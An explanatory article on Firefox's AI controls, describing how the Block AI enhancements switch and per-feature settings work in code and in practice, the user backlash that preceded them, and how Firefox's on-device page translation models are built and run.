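# Firefox's AI controls: what the Block AI enhancements switch covers

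## What Firefox's AI controls are

AI controls are a section of the settings in Mozilla's Firefox browser where users can allow or block the browser's AI features. Mozilla added the section to the desktop browser in version 148, released on 24 February 2026. The Block AI enhancements switch at the top blocks every feature the section covers and any that Mozilla adds to it later. Each feature also has its own menu below the switch, with three settings. Available means Firefox offers the feature, Enabled means the user has opted into it, and Blocked means Firefox hides it and the user cannot use it.

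The section covered five features at launch, which Mozilla describes in a support article, *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*:

- Page translation puts a web page into the reader's preferred language.
- Image descriptions in PDFs are suggested alt texts, the written descriptions that screen readers read aloud, for images a user adds to a PDF.
- Tab group suggestions propose a name for a group of tabs and other open tabs that might belong in it.
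- Key points in link previews sum up the beginning of a page before the user opens the link.
- The sidebar chatbot puts a service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini next to the page.

Mozilla brought the controls to Android and iOS later, on 19 May 2026, as it announced in *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile*. The mobile controls cover a somewhat different set of features, such as voice search on Android and Shake to Summarize on iOS.

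Mozilla's launch post, *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026), addresses people who want nothing to do with AI and people who want useful AI tools. Many users fall somewhere between. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, stef, a Mozilla product manager, explained that the individual menus keep working while the switch is on because someone might want to block AI in general but still find translation useful. One early tester reported doing this. In an interview for Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice president of product, said that a blind person who is firmly against AI may still need the image descriptions, since most people never write alt text.

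The controls do much less for people who object to AI being in the browser at all. Hiding AI features doesn't answer their objection, and probably no setting could. Several such users in the thread stef opened said they were leaving for LibreWolf, a browser other developers build from Firefox's code.

### Models, servers and preferences

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the program on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers until the errors shrink, rather than by writing them by hand. Building software this way is called machine learning. The technique is old and common, and mail programs that learn to recognise spam use it.

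Generative AI is the part of machine learning whose models produce new content, such as text, summaries or images. A chatbot composes a new reply, for example, whereas a spam filter picks one of two labels. Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that he suspects creating content is part of what divides people. The AI controls cover generative features and leave out what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, meaning systems that classify, rank or personalize. The line between the two is not always clear. Mozilla's support article counts page translation as generative AI, but Enzor-DeMeo's essay uses it as an example of plain machine learning.

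Most of Firefox's AI features use on-device models, which run on the user's own computer, so the content they process does not have to leave it. The sidebar chatbot is the obvious exception, because it connects to an outside service. With server processing, the browser sends text to a company's computers, which return an answer. According to stef, Firefox downloads each on-device model when the user first uses the feature that needs it, and deletes the model if the user blocks that feature.

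Firefox stores its settings as named values called preferences. One of them is browser.ml.enable, which can be true or false ("ml" stands for machine learning). The ordinary settings page shows some preferences under readable labels. Far more appear on the about:config page, which users open by typing that name into the address bar and clicking past a warning about the risk.

### Turning AI off before version 148

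Before the controls arrived, some AI features had their own settings, but the only general way to turn AI off was through about:config. In November 2025, UbuntuHandbook's *How to Disable All the AI Features in Firefox Web Browser* (2025) explained how to do this in Firefox 145 by searching for each preference by name and setting it to false. It warned that later versions of Firefox might add, remove or change the preferences.

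The month after the blog post *New Mozilla CEO* (2025) appeared, a reader commented with a list of eleven preferences to set to false and added that a search for "ml." would bring up more. That search would have missed three of the eleven, including browser.tabs.groups.smart.enabled, because "ml." doesn't appear in their names.

Setting the preference browser.ml.enable to false did not turn off all of Firefox's AI features. The guide *Disable AI In Firefox* told readers that it should disable everything, and this seems to have been a common belief. But in Bug 2003760 in Mozilla's public bug tracker, *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*, julienw reported that the chatbot's sidebar and its item in the right-click menu both remained with the preference off, and that there might be other leftovers. Users who don't want AI expect a global switch to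 apply to all of it, but they were changing preferences by hand instead.

The gap probably exists because browser.ml.enable controls the components that run models inside Firefox, and the chatbot's model runs elsewhere. That division is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, but the result was the opposite of what a user worried about privacy would want. The preference that people recommended as the master switch left in place the only one of the five features built around an outside company's service.

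### The December 2025 backlash

In November 2025, Mozilla announced plans to build AI into Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), although the browser already had a chatbot and link previews by then. The trouble started on 16 December, when Enzor-DeMeo, who had led Firefox for the previous year, took over as chief executive of Mozilla Corporation and wrote on Mozilla's blog that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". He also promised in the post that AI would always be a choice and that people could easily turn it off.

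Readers focused on the phrase "AI browser". Tangermann's *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features* collected some of the reactions, including one from a user who had returned to Firefox a year earlier because it seemed to be the last browser without AI. An open letter on Reddit complained that a post about agency and choice had hardly mentioned what users wanted, and that Mozilla habitually neglected basic features. Some of the anger had little to do with AI. Enzor-DeMeo had estimated in an interview that blocking ad blockers in Firefox would bring in another $150 million. He said he didn't want to do it, but a blogger quoted in *New Mozilla CEO* took the remark as a hint that Mozilla had considered it.

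Two promises of an off switch followed within days, both quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (2025). Enzor-DeMeo told users on Reddit, "A real kill switch is coming in Q1 of 2026." Jake Archibald, a Firefox developer, went further on Bluesky and Mastodon, writing that Firefox would have an option to disable all AI features completely, and that it would "absolutely remove all that stuff, and never show it in future".

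Archibald signed the posts personally and said in them that other people at Mozilla worked on the AI features, though Tangermann presented Archibald's words as a company statement. Users understandably took the posts as a specification, but they are better read as one developer's account of a plan.

Archibald also wrote that all AI features would be opt-in, but acknowledged that people disagree about what this means, for example whether a new toolbar button is opt-in. One Reddit user argued that if Firefox needs a kill switch, its AI features are clearly opt-out. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a browser can show a button without asking and still run nothing until somebody clicks it. The setting that Mozilla later named Available works roughly this way. stef told testers that a feature in that state is visible but not active, and that nothing runs or downloads until the user opts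 in.

The switch does not really address a calmer criticism, made by a former Mozilla employee on hidde.blog in December 2025. The writer found most of the features sensible and welcomed a way to turn them off, but worried about wider effects that a switch on one person's computer does nothing to prevent, such as students no longer reading long texts because a machine summarises them, or the electricity grid having to supply more data centres. The writer asked Mozilla for a clear opt-in and better defaults, and asked it never to undo a user's decision to opt out. At launch, Mozilla clearly promised only the last of these.

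The backlash probably made the switch arrive sooner, but the idea seems to predate it. In his August 2026 essay, Enzor-DeMeo called building the switch one of his first decisions as chief executive. He wrote that Mozilla expedited it after the announcement, partly because of the reaction and partly because he too was tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere. But Archibald had mentioned in December that people inside Mozilla were already calling it the AI kill switch.

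### From hidden test to release

By late January 2026, the new settings section was present but hidden in Mozilla's test versions of Firefox, which are Nightly, rebuilt every day, and Beta, which is close to the next release. Tkachenko explained in *Firefox has got the promised “AI turn off” toggle, and more* that users could reveal the section by turning on a preference called browser.preferences.aiControls. They had to do this in about:config, which the new section was supposed to make unnecessary. This probably explains why TechSpot dates the switch's first appearance in Nightly to January, before Mozilla had announced it.

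Testing at this stage showed that blocking the chatbot removed it from the sidebar but left an item for asking AI in the page's right-click menu. Mardak (2026) noted in *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint* that a separate preference controlled that menu, and the new section wasn't changing it. Mozilla fixed this within days, and testers had confirmed the fix in both Beta and Nightly by about 1 February. The same problem had appeared in Bug 2003760. A single feature can depend on several preferences, and a switch must change all of them to block the feature completely.

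Mozilla announced the controls on 2 February in a post credited to Kristina Bravo. News outlets, including Help Net Security in *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features*, attributed its words to Ajit Varma, head of Firefox. Open testing in Nightly began the same day, when stef invited comments on Mozilla's discussion site. Android Authority's *Firefox is giving users the AI tool they really want* (2026) already listed early access as available. The controls reached Beta on 4 February. Mozilla released version 148 to everyone on 24 February, and its *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) list the AI controls first among the new features.

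### What Mozilla promised

The launch post contains three promises, and their exact wording matters.

Mozilla first promised "a single place to block current and future generative AI features in Firefox". This is narrower than the end to all AI features that Archibald had described in December. The promise covers generative AI but not traditional machine learning, and it doesn't cover AI on the websites people visit or in the search engines they use. Mozilla's support article adds that extensions can still call on outside AI services after a user turns on the switch. The article is more definite than the launch post about future features, which stay blocked by default while the switch is on, even if the user has since allowed one or two existing ones.

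Mozilla promises that users who turn on the Block AI enhancements switch won't see "pop-ups or reminders to use existing or upcoming AI features". In its support article, Mozilla also promises that if users block only a single feature, Firefox will stop sending them notifications or prompts about that feature.

Mozilla wrote that users' AI preferences "stay in place across updates". This answered complaints under the GamingOnLinux article, where one reader described having to check about:config again after updates and another predicted that the kill switch would reset itself with every new version of Firefox. The promise covers updates to a copy of Firefox that the user has already set up, but not a new computer. When a user objected on Mastodon that people would have to block AI again on every machine they set up, the Firefox Nightly account replied, in the thread *AI Controls are available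 in Firefox Nightly preferences!*, that another team was still working on syncing the setting.

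## How the Block AI enhancements switch works

Mozilla's support article gives the steps for reaching the switch:

1. Click the menu button and select Settings. On a Mac, open the Firefox menu at the top of the screen and select Settings (Preferences in some versions).
2. Select AI Controls on the left.
3. Turn on Block AI enhancements. Firefox asks for confirmation before it blocks anything.

To block a single feature, a user can leave the switch off and select Blocked from that feature's menu further down the page.

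The menus vary by user because Mozilla doesn't offer every feature in every country and language, and Firefox leaves a feature out of AI controls if it can't work for that user. In Mozilla's *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, a tester tried a few copies of Firefox in languages other than English and found no menus for three of the five features (link previews, image descriptions and tab groups), which left translation and the chatbot. If an administrator manages a feature, its menu stays visible but the user can't change it.

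### Available, Enabled and Blocked

Available and Enabled are the easiest of the three settings to confuse, because Mozilla's support article describes an Available feature as one that the user can see and use. The user still has to opt in to an Available feature, but has already opted in to an Enabled one.

One tester in stef's thread thought people would struggle with the distinction, and asked whether moving a feature from Enabled back to Available would withdraw consent and erase its model. It appears to do both. Comments in Mozilla's source code from April 2026, which is later than version 148, describe the change as a reset that uninstalls the feature's models and returns its related preferences, including the opt-in, to their defaults. Users can't hide a feature and keep its model, because blocking the feature also deletes the model.

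Two of the five features have different menu options from the rest. The translation menu offers only Available and Blocked, and translation works without a separate opt-in. The chatbot menu lists chatbot services in place of Enabled, and choosing one counts as opting in.

### From the click to the block

The account below is based on Firefox's public source code, using copies dated April 2026 from Searchfox, a site for reading that code. These copies are about two months newer than version 148 and include Smart Window, a Firefox window with a built-in AI assistant that Mozilla added after that release, so some details may differ from 148. The code was changing quickly at the time. A copy from January 2026 has only two operations for each feature, enabling and disabling it, while the April code has separate operations for enabling it, blocking it and making it available.

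When the user turns the switch on, Firefox sets it back to off and opens a dialog. In Mozilla's April code, the dialog lists the five original features and Smart Window. Cancelling changes nothing. Blocking starts only when the user presses the confirm button, which is selected by default, so pressing Enter is enough. Firefox doesn't open a dialog when the user turns the switch off.

The dialog annoyed some people who tried it in February. Signez, a tester in the thread stef opened, called it a "scare screen" and a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people away from what they came to do. They pointed out that users already have to find the right part of the settings, and that blocking isn't a destructive action. Another tester thought Firefox should ask for confirmation when people unblock AI, and explain at that point how unblocking affects their privacy.

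Signez is mostly right about the damage, since Firefox can download a deleted model again. But blocking erases the user's previous setting for each feature, and turning the switch off doesn't restore it. That would be a fair reason to show a dialog when the user turns the switch on, but an equally good reason to show one when the user turns it off.

Once the user confirms, Firefox goes through its list of features and does the same things for each:

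1. It checks whether an administrator manages the feature. If so, it leaves the feature alone.
2. It writes "blocked" into the preference that AI controls keep for that feature.
3. It runs the feature's own blocking routine, which turns off older preferences and deletes downloaded files.

Firefox uses two layers of preferences here. The newer ones, whose names begin with browser.ai.control, record the choice made in AI controls. The older ones predate the controls and still determine much of how the features behave. To block key points, for instance, Firefox sets browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled and browser.ml.linkPreview.optin to false and then uninstalls the model. To block translation, it sets browser.translations.enable to false, shuts down the translation engine and deletes the language files.

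The table lists the preferences for the five original features in Mozilla's April code. Firefox watches the preferences in the last column and updates the feature's menu if one of them changes, for example because the user edits it in about:config.

| Feature | Preference for AI controls | Older preferences that Firefox watches |
|---|---|---|
| Page translation | browser.ai.control.translations | browser.translations.enable |
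| Image descriptions in PDFs | browser.ai.control.pdfjsAltText | pdfjs.enableGuessAltText, pdfjs.enableAltTextModelDownload, pdfjs.enableAltText |
| Tab group suggestions | browser.ai.control.smartTabGroups | browser.tabs.groups.enabled, plus three that begin with browser.tabs.groups.smart and end in .enabled, .userEnabled or .optin |
| Key points in link previews | browser.ai.control.linkPreviewKeyPoints | browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled, browser.ml.linkPreview.optin |
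| Sidebar chatbot | browser.ai.control.sidebarChatbot | browser.ml.chat.provider, browser.ml.chat.enabled |

If a blocking routine misses one of the older preferences, part of the feature can stay visible, as happened with the chatbot's right-click item in January.

Firefox goes through the whole list, including features it leaves out of the settings page because of the user's country or language. If someone turns the switch on in a German copy of Firefox and later changes the language to English, the newly visible features should therefore already be blocked.

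After the loop, Mozilla's code sets browser.ai.control.default to "blocked", which matters for features that don't exist yet, and extensions.ml.enabled to false, which affects extensions. It also records in Firefox's usage statistics that somebody turned the switch on. At first Mozilla collected these statistics only for the switch. Mozilla's *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* (2026) explains that version 149 added a record of changes to the individual menus. For the chatbot menu, the record shows that the user chose a service but not which one.

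The function that implements the switch does not change browser.ml.enable, the preference that older guides recommended for turning everything off. This makes sense if users can make exceptions, because someone who blocks AI but allows image descriptions still needs the components that run models.

### What happens to downloaded models

According to the *Architecture* page of Mozilla's developer documentation, Firefox downloads model files from Mozilla's model server or from approved collections on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It keeps the files in a private storage area on the user's computer, along with a small database of their sizes and versions, and checks there for a copy before downloading anything. Translation has a separate system for downloading and storing models. If a block deletes the stored copy and the user later allows the feature, Firefox has to download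 the model again.

The April code writes the preferences before it deletes any files, and the loop moves to the next feature without waiting for the previous one's files to be deleted. If a deletion fails, the routines for key points and translation record the error and continue. The feature would then be off, but its model could still take up disk space.

Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* explains how to view and remove the models that features and extensions have stored, so users can check for leftovers. A tester mentioned that the list of stored models is in the Add-ons Manager. Removing a model there doesn't block the feature that uses it, so Firefox will presumably download the model again the next time the user needs it.

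About a day after the release, in *Is AI Block a cosmetic trick?*, Meem55 pointed to the description beside the switch, which reads "you won't see new or current AI enhancements". Meem55 took this to mean that AI stays in the browser and Firefox only hides it. stef answered that the block is more than cosmetic because the switch deletes downloaded models, removes opt-ins and keeps out new features.

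Somebody who has never used any of the features, though, has no models to delete. By stef's own account, the switch removes entry points for that person and stops notifications, including those about future features. That is close to what Meem55 described, but there is nothing more for the switch to do, since nothing was running.

Meem55 has a point about the program itself, because blocking a feature doesn't remove its code from Firefox. Mozilla's developer documentation describes llama.cpp, one of the components that can run models, as part of the standard Firefox build. Firefox downloads other components on first use, to keep the initial download small, and it isn't clear whether a block removes those too. Code that never runs sends no data and uses only disk space, so leaving it in place hardly affects privacy. Some people still want a browser with no AI in it, and a tester in stef's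 thread asked for a way to uninstall the AI features as one uninstalls an extension.

### How a new feature inherits the block

The loop can only block features that exist when the user turns the switch on. For features added later, Firefox relies on the global preference browser.ai.control.default, which is either "available" or "blocked".

Each feature's own preference starts as "default", which means the user hasn't made a choice about that feature. Mozilla's automated tests of AI controls start with the features at "default" and the global preference at "available". To determine what a feature's menu shows, the settings page checks the feature's own preference first. If that is "blocked", the menu shows Blocked. If it is "default", the page checks the global preference and shows Blocked if that is "blocked". An explicit "available" or "enabled" in the feature's own preference overrides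 the global one.

A feature that arrives in an update with its preference still at "default" is blocked automatically. Mozilla still used this rule in November 2026, when *AIControls*, its page for administrators, had a Default entry that applied to every listed feature unless the administrator configured it separately. By then the list had grown to include speech recognition and custom widgets, each with its own browser.ai.control preference.

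This determines only what the settings page shows. The feature itself also has to respect the global preference before it puts a button anywhere. In a comment in the April translation code, Mozilla's developers acknowledge that the check for whether translation is blocked could look at the browser.ai.control preferences, but that it looks only at browser.translations.enable. This is harmless for translation, because the switch turns that preference off directly. A new feature with the same kind of check could appear as Blocked in the settings and still show up in the browser. Mozilla's developers therefore have to make sure that each feature they add keeps the promise about future features.

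### A worked example

Suppose a user blocks only key points, later turns the switch on, and then allows translation again. An update then adds a new AI feature, and finally the user turns the switch off. The table shows each preference's value after every step, with the setting the user would see in brackets.

| Step | Global preference | Key points | Translation | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
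| Before any changes | available | default (Available) | default (Available) | – |
| 1. Block key points | available | blocked (Blocked) | default (Available) | – |
| 2. Turn the switch on and confirm | blocked | blocked (Blocked) | blocked (Blocked) | – |
| 3. Set translation to Available | blocked | blocked (Blocked) | available (Available) | – |
| 4. Install an update with a new feature | blocked | blocked (Blocked) | available (Available) | default (Blocked) |
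| 5. Turn the switch off | available | available (Available) | available (Available) | default or available (Available) |

In the last row, the user blocked key points before ever touching the switch and might expect them to stay blocked after turning it off. In the April code, they come back as Available. This conclusion comes from reading the code, not testing it in a running browser, and version 148 may behave differently, but the steps in the code are fairly easy to follow.

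When the user turns the switch off, Firefox resets each feature to Available unless it is enabled. Mozilla's code counts key points as enabled only if link previews are on and the user has opted in, and the block turned both of those off. Firefox therefore overwrites the old value for key points with "available". It cannot distinguish the user's own block in step 1 from the switch's blocks in step 2, because both left the same word in the preferences.

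The loop doesn't reset translation because Firefox treats it as enabled whenever browser.translations.enable is true, which it has been since step 3. The user therefore keeps any language files downloaded in the meantime, which a reset would delete.

According to a comment beside the loop in Mozilla's code, turning the switch off resets a feature "unless it was manually enabled". There is no matching exception for a feature the user manually blocked. Another comment describes the blocking half of the loop as returning features to a default, blocked state unless they were already blocked, but the code below it doesn't do that. This comment may be left over from an earlier design. If the switch had left most features at "default" and let them inherit the block, the user's own choices would have stayed distinct from the switch's block.

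The reset would undo a user's decision to opt out, which a former Mozilla employee asked Mozilla on hidde.blog never to do, and Firefox would give no warning. There is still a case for the reset, since a person who turns off a switch that blocks AI may well want all of it back. Key points in the Available state also don't run until the user opts in, so the reset only brings back the offer to use them. Someone who wants just one feature back can leave the switch on and change the setting in that feature's menu.

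The same reset would affect people who turned features off in about:config before version 148. Someone who had set browser.translations.enable to false would see translation as Blocked in AI controls. If that person turned the switch on and later off, Firefox would set the preference to true and start offering to translate pages again.

### Exceptions while the switch is on

The individual menus still work while the switch is on so that people can make exceptions. Users had told Mozilla before the release that they wanted to do this. Mozilla's Mastodon account for web developers, firefoxwebdevs, wrote in *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly* that people had explicitly asked to be able to turn translation back on. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* also uses translation as its example of a feature to allow while the rest stay blocked.

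An exception covers only the feature the user picks. Mozilla later followed the same principle outside the settings page. Mozilla's *Display Blocked by AI Controls Info Message in about:translations*, a change for version 150, describes a planned message on Firefox's translation page with an Unblock button that allows only translation.

Several testers disliked the arrangement. One argued in stef's thread that if the switch is a kill switch, the individual menus should turn grey or disappear, and later added that people who want nothing to do with AI need reassurance that there are no loopholes. Others correctly replied that nobody has to make exceptions. Still, a menu that someone can change by accident is slightly less reassuring than a disabled one, which might matter to a household that shares a computer.

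Another tester, Alarm-Siren, thought the setting name "Blocked" made AI sound malicious and preferred "Disabled". firefoxwebdevs explained that Mozilla chose "Blocked" because disabling a feature can leave a greyed-out button behind, while blocking removes the button as well.

Alarm-Siren also proposed replacing the switch with a setting for the default state of AI features, Available or Blocked. The setting would apply only to features the user hasn't made a choice about. This matches how new features inherit the block, and it fits the name browser.ai.control.default. But in the April code, turning the switch on overwrites the setting for every existing feature that an administrator doesn't manage.

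Anyone who wants exceptions has to turn on the switch first and set the exceptions afterwards. Alarm-Siren advised another tester to do the reverse: set translation and image descriptions to Enabled, set everything else to Blocked, and then turn on the switch. In the April code, turning on the switch last would block the two features the tester wanted to keep. Turning it on first also works for someone who wants to keep all the current features and block only future ones, though Firefox will delete the downloaded models and have to download them again.

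### Extensions

Extensions are small programs, usually from other developers, that users add to Firefox. Since version 134, Firefox has had a trial interface that lets extensions run on-device models. According to Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API*, an extension declares an optional permission named trialML. With it, the extension can ask Firefox to prepare a model for a task such as summarising a text. Firefox downloads the model if it isn't already on the computer. The extension then passes in some text, and Firefox returns the answer without sending the text to a server.

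Extensions that use the interface can run only models from Mozilla's own collection or from two approved organisations on Hugging Face, Mozilla and Xenova, which together offer more than a thousand models. An extension can run only one model at a time, and Firefox may shut it down if the computer is short of memory.

The interface that lets extensions run local models works only while the preference extensions.ml.enabled is true, and the switch sets it to false. Extensions have no menu of their own in AI controls because, according to a comment in Mozilla's April code, the interface is still a trial, so the developers tied it to the switch. A user who blocks AI but wants one extension to keep running a local model would have to change the preference in about:config. The function that carries out the switch doesn't delete models that extensions have downloaded, so those may stay on the computer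 until the user removes them.

Turning the switch off sets extensions.ml.enabled to true, whatever it was before. According to Mozilla's documentation, the interface this preference controls is on by default only in Nightly, and Beta and release users have to turn it on in about:config. If that is still so, a Beta or release user who turns the switch on and then off again could end up with the preference on when it was off before. The practical risk looks small, because an extension still needs the trialML permission.

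Mozilla warns in its support article that the switch doesn't block outside AI services that extensions use. An extension that summarises pages on the user's own computer therefore stops working, while one that sends them to a company's servers still works. For privacy this is the wrong way round, much as it was with browser.ml.enable and the chatbot. It would be hard for Mozilla to fix, because Firefox would have to distinguish an extension's requests to AI services from its other requests. Users who want to block AI completely have to check their extensions themselves.

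### Testing the switch from outside

Reading the code shows what the switch should do, and another way to check is to watch what Firefox sends and receives. For *Thin Line*, an article for Linux Magazine, Quabeck (2026) ran a series of controlled tests with Wireshark, a program that records the traffic passing through a computer's network connection. Because browsers encrypt most of what they send, Quabeck also decrypted the traffic to see what the messages contained as well as where they went.

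The investigation examined whether the switch is really a kill switch and how Firefox treats trackers and advertising by default. Quabeck tested only Firefox because Mozilla presents it as better than other browsers at protecting privacy. The article says the problems uncovered aren't confined to one browser or company, but that remark is about the whole investigation, not the switch in particular.

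Recording network traffic is a good way to catch a browser that downloads a model after the user has blocked it, or sends page text to a chatbot without being asked. It is less useful for on-device features, because a model already on the computer can summarise a page without sending anything. To check that such a model is idle, a tester would have to look at the stored files and processor activity.

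### Whether the setting follows the user to other devices

Firefox Sync copies data such as bookmarks and passwords between devices signed in to the same account. Mozilla says in its general description of the service that browser settings can sync only between desktop versions of Firefox, so a block set on a laptop probably won't carry over to a phone.

It is less clear whether the switch syncs between desktop computers. The Firefox Nightly account replied on Mastodon that syncing was still in the works, which implies that the switch didn't sync at launch. Mozilla doesn't appear to have announced since then that the work is finished, so it's safest to assume for now that users have to turn on the switch on each computer.

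## Page translation

Every Firefox user has had the browser's page translator, Firefox Translations, since version 118, thirty versions before AI controls arrived. Users don't have to opt in, so most people who read foreign-language websites and haven't blocked the feature will have seen Firefox offer to translate one.

### From foreign page to translated text

Suppose a reader who uses Firefox in German opens an article in a Spanish newspaper. The account of what happens next relies mainly on Mozilla's translation code in a Searchfox copy from September 2025, a few months older than version 148.

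Firefox first works out which language the page is in. Most pages declare a language in a tag at the start of their code, but the tags are often wrong. One user of Firefox 118 complained that the browser kept offering to translate a phone-review site from French into English. The site had wrongly tagged its pages as French. Mozilla's *Run language detection before offering a translation* shows that developers closed the report as the site's mistake, then reopened it and changed the browser.

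Since version 137, Firefox has used a language detector, CLD2, to check a page's language tag against its text before offering a translation. Mozilla's *Contributing to Translations* describes CLD2 as already part of Firefox's code. If CLD2's result matches the tag, a panel opens to offer a translation. If they differ, Firefox shows only a translation button in the toolbar. On a page with no tag, the panel opens only if CLD2 reports high confidence in its result.

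Firefox didn't run CLD2 when a page's language tag gave no reason to translate, so a German reader would not have been offered a translation of a Spanish article wrongly tagged as German. Firefox 154, released in August 2026, runs language detection on every page load, according to Sneddon's *Firefox 154 released with translation, AI and UI tweaks* (2026). That should catch mistagged pages like this one.

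The language detector, CLD2, runs even for people who have never translated a page. This is an exception to stef's statement to testers that, under the Available setting, nothing runs or downloads until the user opts in. The exception is minor because CLD2 works on the user's computer and needs no download.

The panel opens at most once per site in each session, and never for languages or sites that the reader has excluded. When the reader clicks Translate, Firefox downloads whatever it doesn't already have:

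- the translation engine, which is the program that runs the models
- the language files, which contain the models themselves

Both come from Remote Settings, a Mozilla service that delivers data to Firefox between releases. Mozilla can therefore improve a model without waiting for a new browser version, and Firefox replaces downloaded language files when newer ones appear.

Each model translates in one direction only, either into English or out of it. To translate the Spanish article into German, Firefox runs the text through a Spanish-to-English model and then an English-to-German one. Translating through English saves Mozilla a great deal of work, because supporting fifty other languages takes 100 models instead of the 2,550 needed to translate directly in both directions between every pair.

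Translating through English is slower and sometimes less accurate. The second model works only from the English text, so it repeats any mistake the first one made. English also lacks some distinctions that Spanish and German share. For example, both languages have familiar and formal words for "you", but the Spanish words become the same word in English, so the German translation may use the wrong one.

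Firefox replaces each piece of text as the engine finishes translating it. It doesn't necessarily translate the whole page. The engineer Erik Nordin explained in Mozilla's *Firefox just got better for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers on Android* that Firefox prioritizes the part being read, which saves memory and processing power on a phone. Selecting Show original in the panel restores the Spanish text.

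According to Mozilla's support page *Firefox Translations*, the feature doesn't translate text in images or videos and may do poorly on pages that mix languages. The 2025 code also excludes PDFs. Until version 154, Firefox didn't translate content that a page embeds from elsewhere in a frame. Since version 128, users have been able to select a sentence, right-click it and translate only that.

Firefox can also translate pages behind a login, because it works on text that it has already displayed. An on-device model helps most here. A cloud service would have to receive the text of a bank statement or a private message to translate it, but Firefox only contacts Mozilla for the language files. A request for Spanish files shows the server that someone at that internet address wants to translate Spanish, but not which page they are reading.

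### The Bergamot project

The engine comes from Bergamot, a research project that set out to run translation in the browser instead of on a company's servers. Mozilla's partners were the universities of Edinburgh, Sheffield and Tartu and Charles University in Prague, and the European Union funded the project through its Horizon 2020 research programme. Ctrl.blog's *On-device browser translations with Firefox Translations* dates the announcement to 2019 and calls the EU a natural supporter, given its 24 official languages.

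Mozilla first released the result as an extension, with eight languages and five more in beta. Progress was slow at first. *Training efficient and open source ML models for private translation in Firefox* (Castelluccio, 2024), a talk given in early 2024, listed only nine released languages, including English. By July 2026, the list in Mozilla's *Translate a webpage with Firefox* had 52 entries, including English and separate entries for simplified and traditional Chinese. Chinese, Japanese and Korean came relatively late, partly because Mozilla first had to change how the engine splits up text.

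The software that trains the models is public. Mozilla's *Training Pipeline* credits Bergamot and two later projects: HPLT, which had EU and British funding, and OPUS-MT, a collection of open translation models.

### How a translation model works

Firefox's translation models are encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turns a sentence into numbers that represent its meaning in context, and the decoder uses those numbers to write the sentence in another language. Take the Spanish sentence "Se sentó en el banco del parque", meaning "She sat on the park bench":

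1. The engine splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token.
2. The encoder processes all the tokens together. In each of its layers, a calculation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's numbers. "Banco" can mean a bank or a bench, and the words for sitting and park shift its numbers towards the bench.
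3. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it takes the encoder's numbers and the tokens written so far, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The engine adds a likely token and repeats the step until the sentence is complete.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(translation | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | source, token 1) × …

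Developers train the model on sentences that people have already translated, adjusting its numbers, called weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the correct translations. The model's decoder composes new text, which is presumably why Mozilla classifies translation as generative AI.

Training a translation model takes millions of sentence pairs, and much of the public data is poor. Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022) mentions film subtitles, whose translators often change the meaning, and websites that were badly translated by machine. Mozilla removes pairs whose sentences don't match in length and uses a separate model to filter out doubtful ones.

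Many languages have too few pairs even before the cleaning. For these, Mozilla takes ordinary text in the target language and has another model translate it into the source language. This gives extra pairs in which the source text is machine-made but the target text, which the translation model has to produce, is real writing.

### How a small model imitates a large one

The best model Mozilla can train this way is too slow for most laptops and, at around 800 MB, is a large download. Mozilla therefore uses it as a teacher model to translate a large amount of text, then trains a much smaller student model on the results, a method called knowledge distillation. Mozilla sometimes uses two to four teachers together, which improves quality slightly.

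The student trains on the teacher's machine translations even when human ones exist. The usual explanation is that human translators render the same phrase in many different ways, while a teacher is more consistent, and a small model can imitate consistent examples more easily. The teacher can also produce more examples by translating text that no person has translated.

Most of the student model's time savings come from the decoder, which runs for every output token, while the encoder runs only once per sentence. In slides on efficient translation, Bogoychev recommends cutting the decoder to one or two layers, replacing attention with a calculation that takes less compute, and shrinking the tables of weights.

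Mozilla has since experimented with using large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to generate training examples. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Mozilla (2025) described using one, Qwen, to generate ten million English–Chinese examples, of which 8.7 million passed a quality filter. Generating and checking them took 333 hours of processor time at $11 an hour, or about $3,700. The experiments included using such data to improve a student already in use and to replace the teacher. A student trained this way would still be small and run on the user's computer, but people who object to how companies build large language models might object to it too.

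### Eight-bit numbers

A model normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which allows about seven significant digits. Mozilla's student models store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. This is called quantization. In its simplest form it uses a scale *s* for a group of weights and stores each weight *w* as a whole number *q*:

q = round(w / s), and later w ≈ q × s

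With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.4237 becomes 42, which the engine reads as 0.42. The weights take up a quarter of the space, and the processor can multiply more of them at once.

The rounding errors are small and tend to cancel out when the engine adds up thousands of products. *Pieces of Eight* (2018) found that 32-bit translation models converted to 8 bits ran faster with no loss of accuracy. Mozilla also trains the student a little further after the conversion so its weights can adapt to the rounding.

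Translation speed depends on SIMD processor instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Firefox checks for them before downloading the engine and doesn't offer translation on computers that lack them.

Bergamot's third way of saving time was the lexical shortlist, which *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (2022) lists beside distillation and quantization. The decoder calculates probabilities only for tokens that are plausible given the words in the source sentence. Firefox seems to have stopped using shortlists. In the September 2025 code, the preference for them is off by default, and Firefox leaves out the shortlist files.

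### Size, speed and quality

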